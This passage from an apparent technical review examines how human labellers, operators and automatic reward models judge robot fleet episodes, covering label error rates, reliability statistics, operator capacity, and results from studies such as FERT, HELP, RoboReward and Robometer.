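| 50% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 98% |
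| 90% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 84% |
| 98.3% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 46% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.005 | 5% |

How much this matters depends on the training method. A method that imitates successes and discards everything else would lose 197 of the 9,830 good episodes and imitate about three bad ones, which is almost harmless. A method like RECAP, which gives a large penalty to episodes judged as failures, would apply more than half of those penalties to attempts that went well.

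One remedy that takes little work is to have a second person review the reported failures, which are only 364 of the 10,000 episodes in the example. If that person has the same error rate and makes mistakes independently, about 98 percent of the failures they confirm will be real. But the errors won't be independent if both people rely on the same bad camera angle.

Agreement statistics also change as failures become rare. Two annotators with error rates of 2 percent agree on 96 percent of labels, whatever the robot's success rate. Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

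kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. For these two annotators, kappa is 0.92 when the robot succeeds half the time but 0.44 when it succeeds 98.3 percent of the time. *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of robots' spatial skills, cautions that kappa understates agreement when one answer is much more common. The low value is still a useful warning here, because the failure labels are less trustworthy at the higher success rate.

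Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, which the calculation doesn't account for. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of trials or fewer. Professional experience doesn't remove the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes in radiologists, security officers and drivers. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

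None of these studies involved robots, and much of the research uses still images, which observers can inspect for as long as they like. A robot's fault may be visible for only a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites older vigilance experiments, which used brief events and also suggested that people find rare ones less often. If a labeller's miss rate rose from 2 percent to 8 or 40 percent, the number of unreported failures in the example would rise from three to 14 or 68 out of 170. People who expect success may also raise fewer false alarms, so the reported failures could become more trustworthy while more real ones go unreported.

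A laboratory could keep its labellers alert by mixing in recordings of known failures. One set of experiments on visual search tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets. It also increased false alarms, which would lower the 46 percent further. In breast screening, inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

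### How many episodes it takes to prove reliability

Verdicts also serve to show that a robot is good enough to leave alone. Suppose it completes n episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A hundred episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent. Showing that it is probably below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such episodes. At four minutes each, that is 200 hours of robot time, or 12.5 hours for a fleet of 16. If one episode fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

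An operator who mislabels 2 percent of episodes would report about 60 failures in 3,000 faultless ones, and someone would have to check each report. Missed failures are worse because nobody knows which episodes to check. If judges catch only 60 percent of failures, n episodes with no reported failures support an upper limit of 5/n on the failure rate, so showing that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 5,000 episodes.

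The test is also valid only if the policy stays the same. A system like SOP, which updates the policy continuously, never accumulates 3,000 episodes on one version. Its operators can freeze a version for testing or assume that later versions are at least as reliable, but the test can't confirm that assumption. Also, 3,000 episodes at one table don't establish how reliable the policy will be under different lighting or with a new batch of boxes.

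Most evaluations are far smaller. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay by the robotics researcher Chris Paxton, describes real-world evaluation as slow and extremely expensive. With 118 successes in 120 trials, the usual textbook formula for a 95 percent interval gives 98.3 percent plus or minus 2.3, which reaches past 100 percent. Wilson's formula avoids that problem:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

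Here p is the observed success rate and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 94 percent to 99.5 percent. At the lower end, the robot fails once in 17 episodes, or about once every 70 minutes at four minutes per episode, and at the upper end, about once every 15 hours. These rates would require very different supervision, and 120 trials are too few to distinguish between them. Ten times as many trials with the same success rate would narrow the interval to between 97.4 and 98.9 percent.

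### Are deployment data worth judging?

If failures carry most of the information and good robots seldom fail, recordings from deployed robots may not be worth much. Paxton argues this in another essay, *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*. He writes that a robot usually has to succeed in 97 to 99.9 percent of its attempts to do useful work, and that the easiest way to achieve this is to constrain the task, for example by fixing where the parts lie. The robot then sees little that is new, and what it does see helps little with the next task. When a failure does occur, the recording provides only one example of it, but fixing it may require many examples of the same rare situation.

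Paxton's example is a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. By his account, its success rate rose from 90.2 to 98 percent in about four months. Collecting 100 failures would have taken about 1,000 episodes at the start and 5,000 at the end.

Some results from earlier sections support Paxton. In the Sirius experiments, policies did at least as well when the researchers discarded the episodes with the fewest interventions. Wang and colleagues included 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail, which is close to Paxton's advice to employ people who invent new situations.

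Tests of weak policies also produce failures much faster than deployment does. Selvaraj and colleagues recorded 2,288 failures in about 26 hours of data, because 73 percent of the attempts failed. A robot that succeeds 98.3 percent of the time would need about 135,000 episodes to produce that many, or roughly 9,000 hours at four minutes each. But the policies in those tests had learned each task from only 50 demonstrations, and their failures may not resemble the rare mistakes of a good policy.

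The reply to Paxton is that rare events happen often in a large fleet. A thousand robots working around the clock, at four minutes per episode, would complete 360,000 episodes a day. Even with a success rate of 99.9 percent, they would fail 360 of them. A policy can also learn from episodes that succeed. In the T-shirt experiment of Amin and colleagues, the policy already succeeded most of the time, and practice mainly made it faster.

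The fleet studies described earlier don't settle the dispute. Live practice raised the score of Wang and colleagues' robots on long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91, which shows that a fleet can learn from its own work. But those robots were still less reliable than Paxton considers necessary for deployment, so they had enough failures to learn from.

Even if a fleet records enough failures, people still have to find them. Labelling a day's 360,000 episodes at ten seconds each would take 1,000 hours. If the labellers got 2 percent of episodes wrong, they would report about 7,200 false failures alongside some 350 real ones. Failures that stop the robot or trigger a takeover are easy to find, but a box with one raised corner looks like the others until somebody inspects it. At this scale, human judgment would limit learning more than the supply of failures.

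The variety of the fleet's work also matters. A thousand robots at identical packing stations would mostly record the same few failures, and those recordings would help with little else. Paxton makes an exception for homes, where robots keep encountering new objects and layouts, although he considers remote help from human operators a very laborious way to collect data there. He also expects the growing number of robots to solve the problem eventually, if they do varied work and their owners share the recordings.

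## How many robots one person can supervise

A larger fleet produces more failures to learn from, but it also produces more episodes to label and more tables to reset. The number of robots that one person can look after depends on how often each robot finishes an episode and how long that episode then keeps the person busy:

robots per operator = time between episode endings on one robot / human time per episode

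In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots each finished an episode about every four minutes (240 seconds). The paper doesn't report how long labels or resets took, but if a label takes 5 seconds and a reset 25, one operator can look after 240/30 = 8 robots, and the fleet needs 12 operators. If the tables reset themselves, one operator can look after 240/5 = 48 robots, and the fleet needs only two. Resets can take far more human time than labels, because putting a phone, a cable, a charger and a manual back in their places takes longer than pressing a key.

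Five seconds is also enough only if a judge can decide by looking at the finished box. To apply the study's full evaluation rules, a judge would have to watch the whole attempt. The median episode lasted 3.2 minutes, so with 24 episodes ending every minute, watching them all at normal speed would take about 77 people. Having people stand by to take over would require just as many.

Even for labels and resets, 12 operators is a minimum because it leaves them no slack. Episodes end at irregular times, and when two robots with the same operator finish together, one has to wait. If each operator has eight robots, and running and service times vary randomly around averages of 210 and 30 seconds, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 52 seconds for the operator. The fleet then completes 18 percent fewer episodes than the simple formula predicts, although the operators are idle 18 percent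 of the time. Giving each operator six robots cuts the wait to 29 seconds and the loss to 11 percent, but the fleet then needs 16 operators.

The actual run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were moving at any time and 31 were standing still. At 24 episodes a minute, that is about 1.3 idle minutes per episode. Faults such as lost network connections account for only about three seconds of this. The rest was resets, breaks and probably a good deal of waiting for an operator. The longest stoppage was the operators' lunch, when the whole fleet paused for an hour. That pause took up 96 robot-hours, compared with 8.3 lost to faults over the entire run. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the number of operators, so we can't tell how many robots each of them supervised.

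Robots that were ready kept working while others waited. The researchers replayed the day's timings as if every policy update had to wait for one episode from each robot. Under that design, the robots would have collected only 33 percent as many episodes. When the researchers replaced each pause with that robot's typical pause, the figure rose to 78 percent, so most of the loss came from variation in pause length.

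A factory might need far fewer resets than a practice floor. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "hard" resets, which need a person, from "soft" ones, which don't, such as a new bin arriving on an assembly line. On a working packing line, an empty box would replace each closed one, so a person would have to clear up only after failures. If 96 robots succeed 98.3 percent of the time, one of them fails about every 2.5 minutes, and clearing up for a minute each time would take less than half of one person's day. Labelling every episode would still occupy two people, so on this line labelling would take more human time than resets.

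### Imitating successes that resemble a failure

The formula above leaves out skilled operators who correct the robots, because the last stage of training in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, does not use them. In the study's approach, called Collective Experience Learning, robots pool their own recordings, and a method named FERT (failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning) selects which parts the shared policy should imitate.

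The software uses each failed episode to search the successful ones for actions to imitate. If the lid topples off the box, for example, the label doesn't show when the problem began, so the software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the last frame. It skips the final frames because they may show only the aftermath. It then searches the successful episodes for moments when a robot was in a similar situation.

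A frozen copy of the policy's vision network turns the three camera images at each moment into a list of numbers. The software adds the joint positions, after scaling the two parts so that neither dominates. The distance d(i, j) measures how much frame i of the failure differs from frame j of a success. Because robots move at different speeds, the software uses dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest way to pair the frames of two recordings in order. For each step forward in the failure, the match moves one or two frames forward in the success:

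cost(i, j) = d(i, j) + smaller of cost(i − 1, j − 1) and cost(i − 1, j − 2)

The match can start anywhere in the successful episode. Once the software has paired the whole query, the lowest total mismatch divided by the number of frames measures how closely the best segment of that episode resembles the failure. The software keeps the ten closest segments, each from a different episode, and extends each by a second at both ends. The extra second at the end shows what the successful robot did next.

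Each chunk of actions in the store has a priority, and training picks chunks in proportion to it. After every search, the software updates the priorities:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the chunk that lies in a retrieved segment

A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely within a retrieved segment, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while the priority of a new chunk outside the segment falls to 0.44. Training then picks the first chunk about 3.3 times as often as the second. If searches prompted by later failures keep retrieving the first chunk, its priority approaches 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. Once those searches stop retrieving it, its priority takes five or six more searches to halve.

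The researchers use a simplified model to explain why this should work. In the model, a task has several independent stages, and its success rate is the product of the stages' success rates. For a small training step, the benefit of imitating one successful example of a stage is proportional to the square of that stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20 percent of the time helps 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5 percent of the time. The proof assumes that the search favours the weaker stages and that learning one stage doesn't disturb another.

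A search based on the last few seconds can miss a failure's earlier cause. If a phone case lies crooked in the box and the lid won't close a minute later, the query shows the lid, so the search will mostly return good examples of closing lids. The policy needs better examples of laying the case flat. The value function in RECAP, the method of Amin and colleagues, can trace such failures back to the earlier mistake.

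### Results on five tasks

FERT started from policies already trained on demonstrations and then on human corrections, through a fleet version of HG-DAgger. The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had contributed no training data. They compared FERT with RECAP and with RLT, which trains a small network to adjust the actions of a frozen VLA model. RECAP and RLT both used further human corrections.

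| Task | Starting policy | RLT | RECAP | FERT | Robots used by FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers in a vase | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 16 |
| Screwing a stool together | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 96 |
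| Average | 81.0% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% | |

The gains on the charging and packing tasks are too large to be due to chance. They also show that robots can become much more reliable without new corrections if people have corrected them earlier and continue to label their episodes.

With 16 robots, FERT used its search to reach 86.7 percent on phone packing, up from 79.2 percent at the start. Without the search, the policy imitated all stored successes equally and fell to 64.2 percent. Both versions used the same kind of label, so the difference came from how the software used the recordings. This is good evidence that informative data can be scarcer than verdicts.

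But other settings also made a large difference. Leaving out the extra second around each segment reduced success to 57.5 percent, a bigger loss than switching off the search. Lowering the factor from 0.88 to 0.8 reduced it to 70.8 percent, and sending new weights to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500 reduced it to 75 percent. Another task might therefore need its own tuning. The study's error bars cover chance in the 120 trials, but not differences that might appear if the same policy were trained again.

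The comparison with RECAP and RLT is less informative because the researchers adapted both methods. Their version of RECAP had one round of data collection and retraining instead of several. It also used a separate, simpler value function for each task, without the original's broad pretraining. For phone packing, RECAP learned from 1,436 episodes, whereas the FERT run collected 9,834.

RLT practised phone packing on a single robot for about 40 episodes, with frequent corrections, and reached 85 percent, close to what FERT achieved with 16 robots. The rise from 79.2 to 85 percent could be luck, but if it is real, a few hours of a skilled operator's time helped about as much as a day of labelling and resets for 16 robots. FERT's advantage is that it kept improving with more robots, though the study did not test whether RLT would too.

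### More robots or more data

The researchers trained FERT on phone packing with six fleet sizes. They also varied the fleet size in the earlier HG-DAgger stage, which started from a policy trained only on demonstrations.

| Robots | Success after imitating corrections | Success after FERT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% | not tested |
| 4 | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 70.8% |
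| 16 | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| 32 | not tested | 92.5% |
| 64 | not tested | 95.0% |
| 96 | not tested | 98.3% |

Small fleets made the policy worse. With eight robots, success fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent on phone packing and from 81.7 to 75 percent on stool assembly. With the smallest fleet the researchers tried, success fell on all five tasks, though by less than three percentage points on two. The researchers suggest that small fleets collect too narrow a range of successes, so the search finds no good match for many failures.

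Every robot practised for the same length of time, so a fleet of 96 collected about six times as much experience as a fleet of 16. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Sixteen robots might do as well as 96 if they practised six times as long.

Variety among robots may also help. After one robot learned stool assembly from corrections, success on the test robots fell from 63.3 to 1.7 percent. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

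More data also required more labels. The 96 robots needed about 1,400 labels an hour, compared with about 200 for Wang and colleagues' 16 robots. The largest fleets gained less from the extra labels. Doubling the fleet from 8 to 16 robots raised the success rate on phone packing by about 16 percentage points, while tripling it from 32 to 96 raised it by about six. Going from 64 to 96 robots took 50% more labels and reduced the failures in 120 trials from six to two, a difference that could be due to chance.

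Corrections stopped bringing large gains much earlier. When the fleet doubled from 8 to 16 robots, success rose by only 2.5 percentage points on phone packing and fell from 80 to 63.3 percent on stool assembly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that this may be because people had limited capacity to monitor the robots and intervene, and because the data changed. An operator with more robots to watch would catch fewer mistakes, but the study doesn't report how many robots each operator watched, and it didn't vary the number of operators while keeping the fleet the same size.

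Operator skill is another plausible explanation. When six operators packed phones by remote control, the best two succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the worst in 5. A larger fleet may need more operators, some of whom will give worse corrections. Having more corrections also helped on at least one task. Combining those collected at all fleet sizes raised phone packing from 67.5 to 79.2 percent, but added less than one percentage point on the charging task.

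### Two operators for twelve robots

Another way to save human time is to keep the corrections but divide the work differently. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots.

The first person, the Teleoperator, sits in one place with a virtual-reality headset and only corrects robots. This job needs the most training. To insert a test tube, for example, the Teleoperator must consistently slow down near the rack and lift the gripper high enough for the tube to clear the hole, because the policy will copy these habits. Learning such patterns often takes weeks or months.

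The second person, the Floor Operator, walks among the robots, resets the scenes and decides when a robot needs help. To call for help, the Floor Operator presses a key on a portable keyboard, which stops the robot and alerts the Teleoperator, whose headset switches to that robot's cameras. The Teleoperator then corrects a robot that the Floor Operator has judged to need help.

The Floor Operator also learns where the policy tends to fail and, when resetting a scene, can set up those situations to collect more informative data. Zhai and colleagues use the operator's key presses as labels to train a vision-language model, pairing the moments when the operator called for a takeover with counterexamples from normal running. The model can then request takeovers itself.

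The two jobs have different limits. For the Teleoperator, the capacity formula becomes

robots per Teleoperator = time between takeovers on one robot / time per correction

If a robot needs help every ten minutes and a correction takes one minute, one teleoperator can serve ten robots. As training improves the policy, each robot needs help less often, so one person can supervise more of them. Resets don't become rarer like this, because successful attempts need them too. On a task of putting a beaker into a refrigerator, training raised the success rate from 20 to 80 percent, but the average attempt still took about 70 seconds.

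At that pace, if twelve robots never waited, one of them would finish an attempt about every six seconds. One person can hardly empty a refrigerator and replace a beaker that quickly, so some of the robots probably stood idle much of the time. The published throughputs don't include this idle time, because they match the success rate divided by the time per attempt. A robot could achieve the refrigerator policy's 42 successes an hour only if its scene were reset instantly.

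After one or two rounds of training, the policies succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of trials on four tasks, up from 20 to 55 percent. The training used 1,627 corrections in total. These results show that two people can collect enough corrections from twelve robots to improve a policy substantially. Whether splitting the jobs is better than having each person do everything for six robots remains untested, because both sides of the study's comparisons used the same two-person arrangement. They differed in whether a model was used to select useful parts of the robots' own recordings.

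### Deciding which robot gets attention

HELP relies on a person to notice most problems, which becomes harder as the fleet grows. In the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most of their episodes while others failed in most of theirs, so dividing attention equally would waste much of it. Hoque and colleagues let software assign people to robots. They note that earlier research on how many robots a person can control, called "fan-out", mostly assumed that the robots' policies stay fixed. If the robots are learning, helping one now can reduce the help all of them need later.

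To compare ways of assigning people, they define a return on human effort:

return on human effort = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + human time)

This is roughly the reward per robot divided by the time each person spends helping. The 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 2,000 tasks, each worth a reward of 1, and the supervisors spend a total of 100 units of time helping. The return is 0.1 × 2,000/101, or about 2.0. If better assignments cut the helping time to 50 units for the same number of completed tasks, the return rises to about 3.9.

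Human time here includes steering a robot and resetting it by hand, but not watching robots or waiting for a request. A company also pays for the time spent watching and waiting, which may take up most of the day for an operator who has to monitor a fleet for safety.

The assignment method gives every robot a priority score at each time step. It sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores, and robots with a score of zero get no help even if a supervisor is free. Supervisors finish any reset they have started and stay with a robot for a minimum time, so that they don't keep switching between robots.

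The version that worked best sends supervisors first to stuck robots, which do nothing until somebody resets them. Next come robots whose policy is uncertain, measured by how much several networks disagree about the next action, and then robots likely to get stuck soon. At the start of training, the software ignores stuck robots because a poor policy would soon get them stuck again. Supervisors help more at that stage by steering a few robots, which gives the policy examples to learn from.

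Hoque and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated robots with 10 supervisors in three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. The new rule produced the most successes in every task, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Putting resets first was a weakness in the cube task, because the robots were still so bad at turning the cube that each reset mainly led to another drop.

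The simulated supervisors were trained programs, which respond instantly and never tire. In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed a cube across a table, and the new rule's advantage was small. This was partly because people often had several equally good pushes to choose from. Learning from their varying choices made the policy uncertain, so it requested help it didn't need. The method also assumes that supervisors always know what is going on and can switch robots without delay. If a correction takes 20 seconds but the supervisor first needs 10 seconds to understand the scene, they can serve a third fewer robots.

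Software that directs attention could also reduce the false approval that arises when nobody is watching a robot. However, it can miss errors that a policy makes confidently. If the policy has learned to scrape the phone along the edge of the box every time, its networks' outputs will agree and the robot will not get stuck, so the software will not alert a supervisor.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

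Hoque and colleagues name the driverless taxi companies Waymo and Zoox among those whose machines, when at risk or stuck, call on remote humans. The capacity formula applies here too, with requests for help in place of episode endings. For example, suppose a car asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes; one assistant can then serve 30 cars. A taxi fleet could therefore need far fewer people per machine than a room of phone-packing robots. A taxi can begin its next trip where the last one ended, so nobody has to reset the scene, and nobody has to label every trip to keep the cars running.

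The number of cars per assistant therefore measures how much help the fleet needs to keep moving, not how much human judgment it needs in order to learn. Hoque and colleagues separate interventions that train a policy from those that only rescue a robot whose policy is fixed. Suppose a car stops behind a parked van and a remote assistant confirms that it may drive round. The car can continue, but the assistant's answer becomes training feedback only if the company stores it and uses it to judge the car's decision to stop. If another car brakes too late at a crossing and never requests help, the assistant has no chance to judge its braking.

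## Replacing the human judge with a model

An automatic judge is a model that scores recordings in place of a person. It could review every recording, including those of events nobody watched, such as a car braking too late at a crossing. It could also supply the 1,400 success labels an hour that the 96 phone-packing robots needed. Researchers have built many such models since 2025, but they are weakest at recognising failure.

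### Three kinds of output

An automatic judge usually receives the camera images of an attempt and the written instruction. A success detector outputs yes or no, or a probability of success. A progress model estimates how much of the task is done, either at every moment or once at the end. A preference model receives two recordings and picks the better one. A survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), adds value functions and models that combine several outputs to these three types.

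Success detectors learn from examples labelled 1 or 0, and HIL-SERL had to train a new one for every task. Progress labels take almost no work if the recording is a successful demonstration, because software can assign them by elapsed time. The frame a quarter of the way through gets 0.25, and the last frame gets 1. Preference models learn from pairs with a known winner, such as a demonstration and a failed attempt at the same task.

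All three need examples of failure, and public robot datasets contain few. People recorded most of that data for policies to copy, so they had no use for failed attempts. Failures are also harder to label, because progress doesn't always increase with time. If a robot picks up a marker, carries it to the pen holder and drops it, its progress rises and then falls, and somebody has to mark where. A progress model trained only on successes can fit its data by assuming that later frames are more complete, which is wrong for the dropped marker.

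One solution is to cause failures on purpose. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) take successful recordings from a simulator, return to the moment before a subtask, change one thing (such as the height of the grasp) and run the subtask again. They keep a failure only if it is visible in the recording and the robot could still recover from it. Because they know what they changed, they know what caused each failure. The method works only where a simulator can restore the exact scene.

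### How RoboReward makes failures from successes

*RoboReward*, published in January 2026, derives examples of failure from recordings of physical robots without making new video. Its main source is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The researchers took at most 1,200 episodes from each data set in the collection and gave each one the top score of 5. They then used two methods to produce lower scores.

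The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model describes what happens in the video, and a language model proposes other instructions for which the same behaviour would be a partial or complete failure. A robot that puts a pepper into a pot has made some progress on an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, but none on an instruction to clean the pot. The second method cuts the video short, so that the pepper never reaches the pot, and leaves the instruction unchanged. Another model checks every new example against a scoring guide and rejects those that don't fit. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means everything is done.

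The researchers added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score how far each attempt got. These recordings include natural failures, but from only one type of robot. The complete data set has 54,135 examples: 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. No task description appears in more than one of these groups, and a person verified every test example.

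A five-point score was chosen over a success label because of a small experiment in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score improved almost as fast as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned success label did much worse. Policies trained with judges that made smaller errors also performed better, with a correlation of 0.83.

RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B are judges with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, both trained from an existing vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. The accompanying benchmark measures the average distance between a judge's score and the verified score. RoboReward 8B had the smallest error of 22 models, at 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. RoboReward 4B had an error of 0.845, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about robots, had 0.906.

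Much of this accuracy comes from training on the manufactured failures. Without them, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the RoboArena recordings, where the failures are natural, leaving out the manufactured ones made almost no difference (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them). Most of the benchmark comes from the same process as the training data, so the overall figure probably overstates how well these judges recognise real robot failures.

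### Learning under three sources of reward

The researchers then trained a physical WidowX arm with rewards from three sources: a person, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The tasks were to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to pull out a drawer. Neither setting was in the two models' training data. Each run lasted 6,000 time steps, and the table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
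|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With RoboReward's rewards, the robot's success rate was 25 percentage points lower than with human rewards on the first task and 10 points lower on the second. These gaps are five and two trials out of 20, so chance could explain either. RoboReward produced 64 percent of the improvement that human rewards did on the first task and 88 percent on the second. Its advantage over Gemini on the monkey task, ten successes to two, is less likely to be due to chance.

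The automatic judge saved very little human time in RoboReward's experiment. An episode lasted at most 70 steps, so a run contained roughly 100 episodes. At ten seconds per label, a person could judge them all in about 17 minutes. The saving matters for a fleet that produces thousands of episodes a day, but the experiment did not test that scale.

### Adding comparisons between attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) produces all three kinds of output. Given one recording, it predicts progress and the probability of success at every frame. Given two, it also predicts which one better follows the instruction. The comparisons let it learn from failures that nobody has scored, because a failed attempt can be ranked below a demonstration without anyone deciding whether it got 30 or 60 percent of the way.

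Its training data contain over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, with some videos of people. Software makes the comparisons in three ways. It pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task. It pairs recordings of two different tasks, gives both the instruction for one of them, and sets the progress of the recording that doesn't match to zero. It also plays part of a demonstration backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and pairs this with the normal version. Every recording is reduced to eight frames so that its length can't reveal which one failed.

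Liang and colleagues tested the judge on 976 new recordings from three institutions by having it rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. They measured agreement with the true order on a scale from −1 to 1. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. RoboReward 4B and 8B scored 0.50 and 0.47. The version trained only on progress reliably gave higher scores to later frames of successful recordings (a correlation of 0.93), so that common test is a poor measure of whether a judge can recognise failure.

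In a test on a physical Franka arm, Liang and colleagues used a judge model to supply the rewards and end each episode, while people only reset the scene. Within 45 minutes, a VLA model's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent under Robometer and to 55 percent under RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 percent under Robometer and did not improve under RoboReward. The comparison used the smaller of the two RoboReward models, which is less accurate than the larger one on RoboReward's own benchmark.

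Newer judges have smaller errors on that benchmark. *D&A* (2026) has a vision-language model describe an attempt first and then assess it separately. This method had an error of 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 had the same error without the extra step when set to reason for longer, so general-purpose models have caught up with January's specialised judge. *FLORA* (2026) introduces another specialised judge and reports an error of 0.40 for it, compared with 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and the published 0.665 for RoboReward. These are the developers' own figures, and the two papers report different errors for Astra, probably because they query it differently.

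The ranking of judges also changes from one test to another. *RoboValue* (2026) measured how closely judges' scores tracked progress through a task. On unfamiliar robots, Robometer scored 87 out of 100 and RoboReward 8B scored 80. In unfamiliar surroundings, RoboReward scored 83 and Robometer 81. A company choosing a judge would therefore have to test the candidates on its own robots.

### Cutting a recording into useful and harmful parts

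A policy that imitates a whole successful episode also copies its mistakes, such as dropping a charger before picking it up again and inserting it.

VLAC-CUT, the judge in Zhai and colleagues' two-operator system, divides a robot's recording into four kinds of segment: progress, idling, actions that cause a failure, and recovery. The software discards the idling and failure segments, and the policy trains on the rest, together with human corrections and the original demonstrations. RECAP would have kept a failed action such as a drop and marked it as negative, but Zhai and colleagues found no reliable enough way to use such actions as negative examples with their kind of policy.

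To find the cuts, VLAC-CUT estimates progress over the course of the attempt. In its training labels, zero represents the starting situation, and negative values mean the robot has made things worse, for example by knocking over the beaker it was supposed to move. The data set has 375,172 progress labels on 28,167 recordings, about an eighth of them set aside for testing. Some of the data comes from a new collection that deliberately includes dropped objects, failed grasps and recoveries. Training also uses reversed sequences of progress labels, so the model can't rate frames higher just because they come later.

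Zhai and colleagues compared how well judges recognised failed or incomplete endings in the test recordings. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most failures and raises few false alarms. VLAC-CUT scored 61 out of 100, RoboReward 35 and Robometer 30. The best prompted general-purpose model scored 49. VLAC-CUT was still far from reliable, even though it had the advantage of training labels that followed the same scheme as the test labels.

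The researchers then measured how much the selected segments helped when the number of human corrections was fixed. In each round, two policies started from the same point and learned from the same corrections, but only one also learned from the segments.

| Task and round | Human corrections | Success at the start | With corrections only | With corrections and segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker into refrigerator, first | 201 | 20% | 35% | 45% |
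| Beaker into refrigerator, second | 242 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Microplate into reader, first | 168 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Microplate into reader, second | 134 | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Moving test tubes, first | 352 | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Moving test tubes, second | 300 | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Stir bar and beaker onto stirrer | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% |

The segments made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large, with an average of 2.2, and the gain in throughput 1.2 to 3.4 times as large. The effect was usually larger in the second round, when the better policy produced more successful recordings to choose from.

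Both policies were trained on the same number of corrections, but the second also got 100 to 334 additional segments. Zhai and colleagues didn't train a policy on the same recordings without cutting them, so some of the gain may come from having more data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* indirectly supports the cutting, since its policy got worse when it imitated all stored successes equally.

### Sending only the uncertain comparisons to people

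People and models can also share the judging. In PrefVLM, the method from *Preference VLM* (2025), a vision-language model compares pairs of short clips, and people judge only the pairs where its answer looks doubtful.

To find these pairs, the software trains a reward model on the answers and checks how surprising each answer is to it:

surprise = −log(probability that the reward model gives to the answer)

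Mislabelled pairs tend to stand out early in training, because a network learns the general pattern before it memorises exceptions. The software calculates the surprise of each answer as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gives it. It accepts answers with low surprise, reverses those with very high surprise, and sends a random selection of the rest to people. If the limits are 0.5 and 2.5, it keeps an answer with a probability of 90 percent (a surprise of 0.11), swaps the winner and loser in one with 5 percent (3.0), and may send one with 40 percent (0.92) to a person. The human answers then train both the reward model and the vision-language model.

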